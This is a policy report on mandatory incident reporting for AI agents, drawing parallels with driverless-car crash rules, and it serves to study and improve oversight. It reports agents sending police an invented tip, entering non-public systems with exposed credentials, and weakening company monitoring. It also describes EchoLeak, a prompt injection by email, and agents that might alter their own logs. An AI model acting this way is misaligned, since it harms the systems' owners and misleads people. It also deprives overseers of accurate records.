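If the false tip in Philadelphia had carried an ID, the police could have learned on July 18 that an AI agent had written it and which company to contact. An ID would have been less certain to help in the Medicare case, because an agent that breaks in through a security flaw may never reach a point where the site asks for identification. For an ID to help there, OpenAI's own network would have had to attach one to everything the agent sent.

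Police can spot a car without plates, but a website often can't tell an agent without an ID from a person. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate people from software, are unreliable. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with faster or simpler access as an incentive to use them. IDs also create a security risk, since thieves could steal them or use them to pick out valuable targets. An ID would therefore help most with companies that are careless but law-abiding, a description that fits the known cases of 2026 better than a criminal's agent.

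### Witnesses outside the company

Austin's school district caught Waymo's violations because its buses had cameras. A website's server logs could similarly record what an AI agent does there, but someone has to know to check them. The Philadelphia tip, for example, sat in the police department's records for 81 days.

Chan and colleagues propose having agents report incidents they observe. Suppose a buyer's agent receives a message from a seller's agent with hidden instructions to reveal the buyer's bank details. The company running the seller's agent might never see the message's effect, but the buyer's agent could save the message and file a report. The system would need tools for collecting evidence and submitting reports, a filter for worthless reports, and a way to analyse the rest at scale. It could also cover agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors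 them.

This design has not been tested, and agents can produce convincing false reports very easily. An attacker might send thousands to distract a regulator from a real incident. Chan and colleagues suggest that linking reports to verified identities could reduce the problem. A regulator should still treat an agent's report as a reason to question the company, not as proof. The California DMV can do the same after a credible tip from the public.

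News coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. Abraham and colleagues compared media-based records of driverless car incidents with California's mandatory collision reports. The monthly counts were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When used to judge which phase of risk the technology was in, the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Coverage of AI agent incidents is probably even patchier, because car crashes are more public and more newsworthy.

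A regulator could detect some misconduct itself by running decoy websites, such as an imitation tip form or a badly secured file server, and recording which agents misused them. It would not have to wait for a real victim, though companies might train their agents to recognize the decoys.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

An agent can leave a better record than a car, because much of what it does is already text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the possible causes of an incident to identify which records an investigator needs. System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and any misleading information the agent met. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the paper doesn't claim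 that agents think like people.

In the Philadelphia case, for example, the instructions banned logging in but not submitting forms, which was one contextual factor. The decision to send police an invented sighting was a cognitive error. Anthropic would need its training records to find out whether a system factor made that decision more likely.

Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report at once from what it should keep in case investigators ask.

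| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System documents | The exact model and system version, with links to public documentation | Details of training and design, and a log of changes between versions |
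| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did with each tool, what came back, how it got access, and any errors |

The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had misclassified the email's hidden commands as the user's request or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those faults would need different repairs, and distinguishing between them would require the logs.

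*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed form for recording incidents in which an attacker compromises an agent. Two lead authors drafted it by combining the views of 23 experts from universities and industry. People filling in the form would repeatedly have to state both what the agent could do by design and what it did during the incident. For example, a purchasing agent might be meant to get approval for every order, but have been running without approval when it bought the wrong goods. The form also covers changes to the agent's memory, the chain of people and agents that passed on the task, and whose identity the agent used for each action.

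The draft is preliminary and covers only security incidents, though it suggests that the description of the agent could also suit cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The field for the authentication tokens that the agent used needs more care, because a report that included a working token would give its readers access to the system.

Either scheme could fail if a company deletes its records before it discovers an incident. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. OpenAI may have taken more than 30 days to discover the Medicare breach, and Anthropic certainly took longer than that to discover the false tip. Both incidents happened in internal runs whose records still existed. If they had happened in customers' runs under a 30-day limit, the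 evidence could have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

The logs required by the EU's AI Act must be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool use, memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short, since in August 2026 Anthropic found a case of unauthorized access that dated from January. A year would be a safer minimum for agents that can use the live internet, even though longer storage costs more and exposes more private data if someone steals the logs.

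Investigators also need to know that the logs are genuine. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter its own records, and OpenAI has already described agents that weakened its monitoring. Companies should therefore store logs where the agent can't change them. Even in a genuine log, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

### What to count instead of miles

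Regulators need a measure of exposure for agent incidents, as they do for crashes. They could use runs, hours of operation or actions taken with tools instead of miles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure and harm separately.

None of the units for counting agent activity is as good as a mile is for driving. An agent might look up a train time in one run and work for ten hours across 200 websites in another. A company could also lower its incident rate without changing how its agents behave. If it had ten incidents in a million runs on the live internet, and then added nine million incident-free runs inside its own network, the rate would fall by 90%.

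Companies would do better to count opportunities for a particular mistake, just as the best measure for school buses is the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered. For false submissions, a company could report how many forms its agents had sent to outside websites. For break-ins, it could report how many runs encountered a login page or another barrier. Software can count these events automatically, so they are easier to count than bus encounters.

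Even with a good measure of how much agents are used, serious incidents may be too rare to calculate reliable rates for some time. Abraham and colleagues had the same problem with driverless cars. Incidents per mile appeared to fall, but the drop could have been due to chance.

### Penalties for false reports and limits on agents

Penalties for false or incomplete reports would work for AI agents almost unchanged, because they apply to the company. Prosecutors charged Cruise over what people at the company left out of a report, and they could apply the same principle to a developer that described its agent's break-in as a routine test.

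Penalties can discourage record-keeping. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies deliberately document less when they fear lawyers will use the documents against them. A reporting rule for AI agents should therefore penalize missing logs at least as heavily as late reports, so that a company can't save money by keeping no records to disclose.

California's freeway restriction on Waymo also has a plausible equivalent for AI agents. A regulator could bar a company's agents from submitting forms to government websites, require human approval for payments, or keep internal test agents off the live internet. Each measure would address a specific fault and leave the company's other products running.

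The DMV can restrict Waymo because Waymo needs a DMV permit. California's and New York's AI laws require developers to report certain incidents but don't require a permit for each agent, so a regulator would need a new power or a court order to restrict one. Violations would also be harder to see, because an agent on a forbidden website may look like any other visitor, whereas any driver can notice a Waymo on a freeway.

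People can sometimes undo an agent's actions, which is an advantage over cars. Chan and colleagues propose systems for doing this, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. A regulator could require such systems for purchases and bookings. They wouldn't help with stolen files, and companies might supervise their agents less if somebody else bore the cost of reversing mistakes.

### A model rule, applied to the Medicare breach

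The table sets out a short rule modelled on the federal crash order and applies it to OpenAI's agent, which entered the Medicare statistics portal on June 19, 2026. The numbers in the rule are illustrative.

| Rule | Result in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| **Reporter.** The company that built the model and the company that ran the agent are both responsible. One complete report is enough. | OpenAI did both, so it reports alone. |
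| **Trigger.** An agent entered a non-public system, changed data, moved money or sent false information to a public body, without permission. Alleged events count, and harm isn't necessary. | Reportable, because the agent retrieved non-public files. |
| **Place.** The affected system can be in any country. | Covered, although the portal was in Australia. |
| **Engagement.** The event counts even if the agent had stopped, or a person had taken over, before the damage appeared. | No effect on the result. |
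| **Search.** The company checks the logs of internet-connected agents within 14 days of each run. | Due by July 3. |
| **Notice.** The clock starts when the company has information that an event probably happened, even if unverified. | July 3 if the search works. Otherwise August 12 at the latest. |
| **Warning.** The company contacts the affected organization's security staff within 72 hours, by phone as well as in writing. | July 6 or August 15. OpenAI sent an email on September 10. |
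| **Report.** The regulator receives a report within five days of notice. | July 8 or August 17. |
| **Contents.** The report covers the task, permissions, model version, actions, any data or credentials taken, and whether the weakness is still open. The company corrects it if the facts change. | OpenAI has to state whether the agent took credentials, a point on which accounts differ. |
| **Records.** The company keeps logs for a year and reports the number of internet-connected runs each month. | OpenAI still had the logs in August. The number of runs gives the regulator a basis for a rate. |
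| **Enforcement.** Late, false or incomplete reports and warnings cost up to $27,874 a day. The regulator can also restrict the type of agent involved. | A warning 26 days late costs up to about $725,000. |

The duty to search makes the biggest difference. If a required search had succeeded, Services Australia would have been warned 66 days earlier, compared with 26 days earlier under the other deadlines alone. But a rule can't guarantee that a search succeeds. OpenAI had billions of runs to review, and the false tip was not among the cases that Anthropic disclosed after its search. A regulator could reasonably punish a company for failing to search, but not for every incident that a search misses.

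The rule would also draw an awkward line between two cases involving OpenAI. The company would have had to report its model's use of exposed credentials at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. But the files from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appear to have been public, so OpenAI might not have had to report that case unless the agent had got around a restriction to reach them.

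The fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI would probably worry more about being barred from running internal agents without safeguards on the live internet, just as losing its permits hurt Cruise more than the fines did.

### Too many reports, and what they might reveal

A broad rule could bring a regulator more trivial reports than it can handle. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, serious events and accepting voluntary reports of the rest. The crash order has a similar division between five-day and monthly reports. Anthropic's search found four cases of unauthorized access to real systems in 481 million transcripts, which suggests that a narrow trigger would produce few reports. Voluntary reports are more likely to overwhelm the regulator, especially if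 agents can file them.

Companies also worry about trade secrets and their customers' privacy. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that no single case stands out. This would protect privacy, but categories alone could leave out important facts. In the vehicle reports, only the narratives showed that remote drivers were steering some of the Tesla robotaxis that crashed. It would be better if companies gave the regulator a full narrative and proposed specific words to withhold from the public, and the regulator decided whether to withhold them.

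The security objection is more serious for agents than for cars. A public account of how an agent got into a server could help someone else do the same before the owner secures it. That is a good reason to warn the affected organization first and delay publication until it has fixed the weakness. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might cause an incident on purpose to force a competitor to disclose confidential information. To address this, they distinguish the evidence a company must preserve from the much smaller part it must disclose.

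*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to concerns about cost by arguing that companies pay for reporting only when an event occurs, and that regulators can ask for less paperwork when the event is minor. This is right about the cost of writing reports, which NHTSA estimates at about $253 each, so four would cost roughly $1,000. But it leaves out the cost of searching for incidents to report, which carmakers raised in their dispute with NHTSA. For agents, searching would be by far the larger expense. Large developers already have automated systems that could do it, while a small business that uses someone else's agent doesn't, so the duty to search should fall mainly on developers and hosting companies.

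### Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as models

Several of these researchers draw on driverless cars, while others prefer older systems. Abraham and colleagues chose driverless cars because California has crash and mileage records for them. Gailmard and colleagues cite NHTSA's order as evidence that quick reports can reveal software faults in time for a recall, although the one-day deadline they describe no longer applies.

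Aviation reporting is the most popular alternative to vehicle reporting. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and other staff voluntarily report problems to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to penalize the people who filed them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pustozerova and colleagues favour the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory reporting with protection for the people who report.

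Wei and Heim doubt that the voluntary American model would suit AI. When US railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run another of the aviation regulator's voluntary programmes. The harms from AI also extend across many industries. These are strong reasons not to rely on voluntary reports from companies, but weaker reasons against a confidential channel for employees. More than 100 people attended the Cruise meeting where the dragging came up, and any of them could have used such a channel.

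Medicine combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Drug and device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious problems, while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues like this model because it can uncover harms that nobody thought to list beforehand. Expectations for voluntary reporting should be modest, because by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, 90% of the reports in the agency's central database come from manufacturers required to file them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees healthcare partly as a warning because its lack of a shared framework led to fragmented and inconsistent reporting.

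Cybersecurity is the closest parallel to the Medicare case. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US government and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to such attacks. By 2022, all 50 states required businesses to notify people whose personal information had leaked. A rule for AI agents should include this duty to warn victims, which the main AI reporting laws lack. It should avoid the duplication in cybersecurity reporting, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements across 22 agencies.

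Cybersecurity reporting has a basic mismatch with agents because it normally assumes that the company filing the report is the victim of an outside attacker. In the Medicare case, the company with the evidence was running the agent that intruded, so it had more reason to play down the event. Mandatory reporting by vehicle companies is therefore a better model for the developer's duties, even if the idea of warning the victim is borrowed from cybersecurity.

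CSET also recommends an investigative safety board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. The NTSB does this for vehicles. In Austin, the bus cameras recorded the violation of January 12, but it took an NTSB investigation to uncover the remote assistant's mistake. A board for agents would need the power to obtain logs from both the developer and the deployer, particularly when each blames the other.
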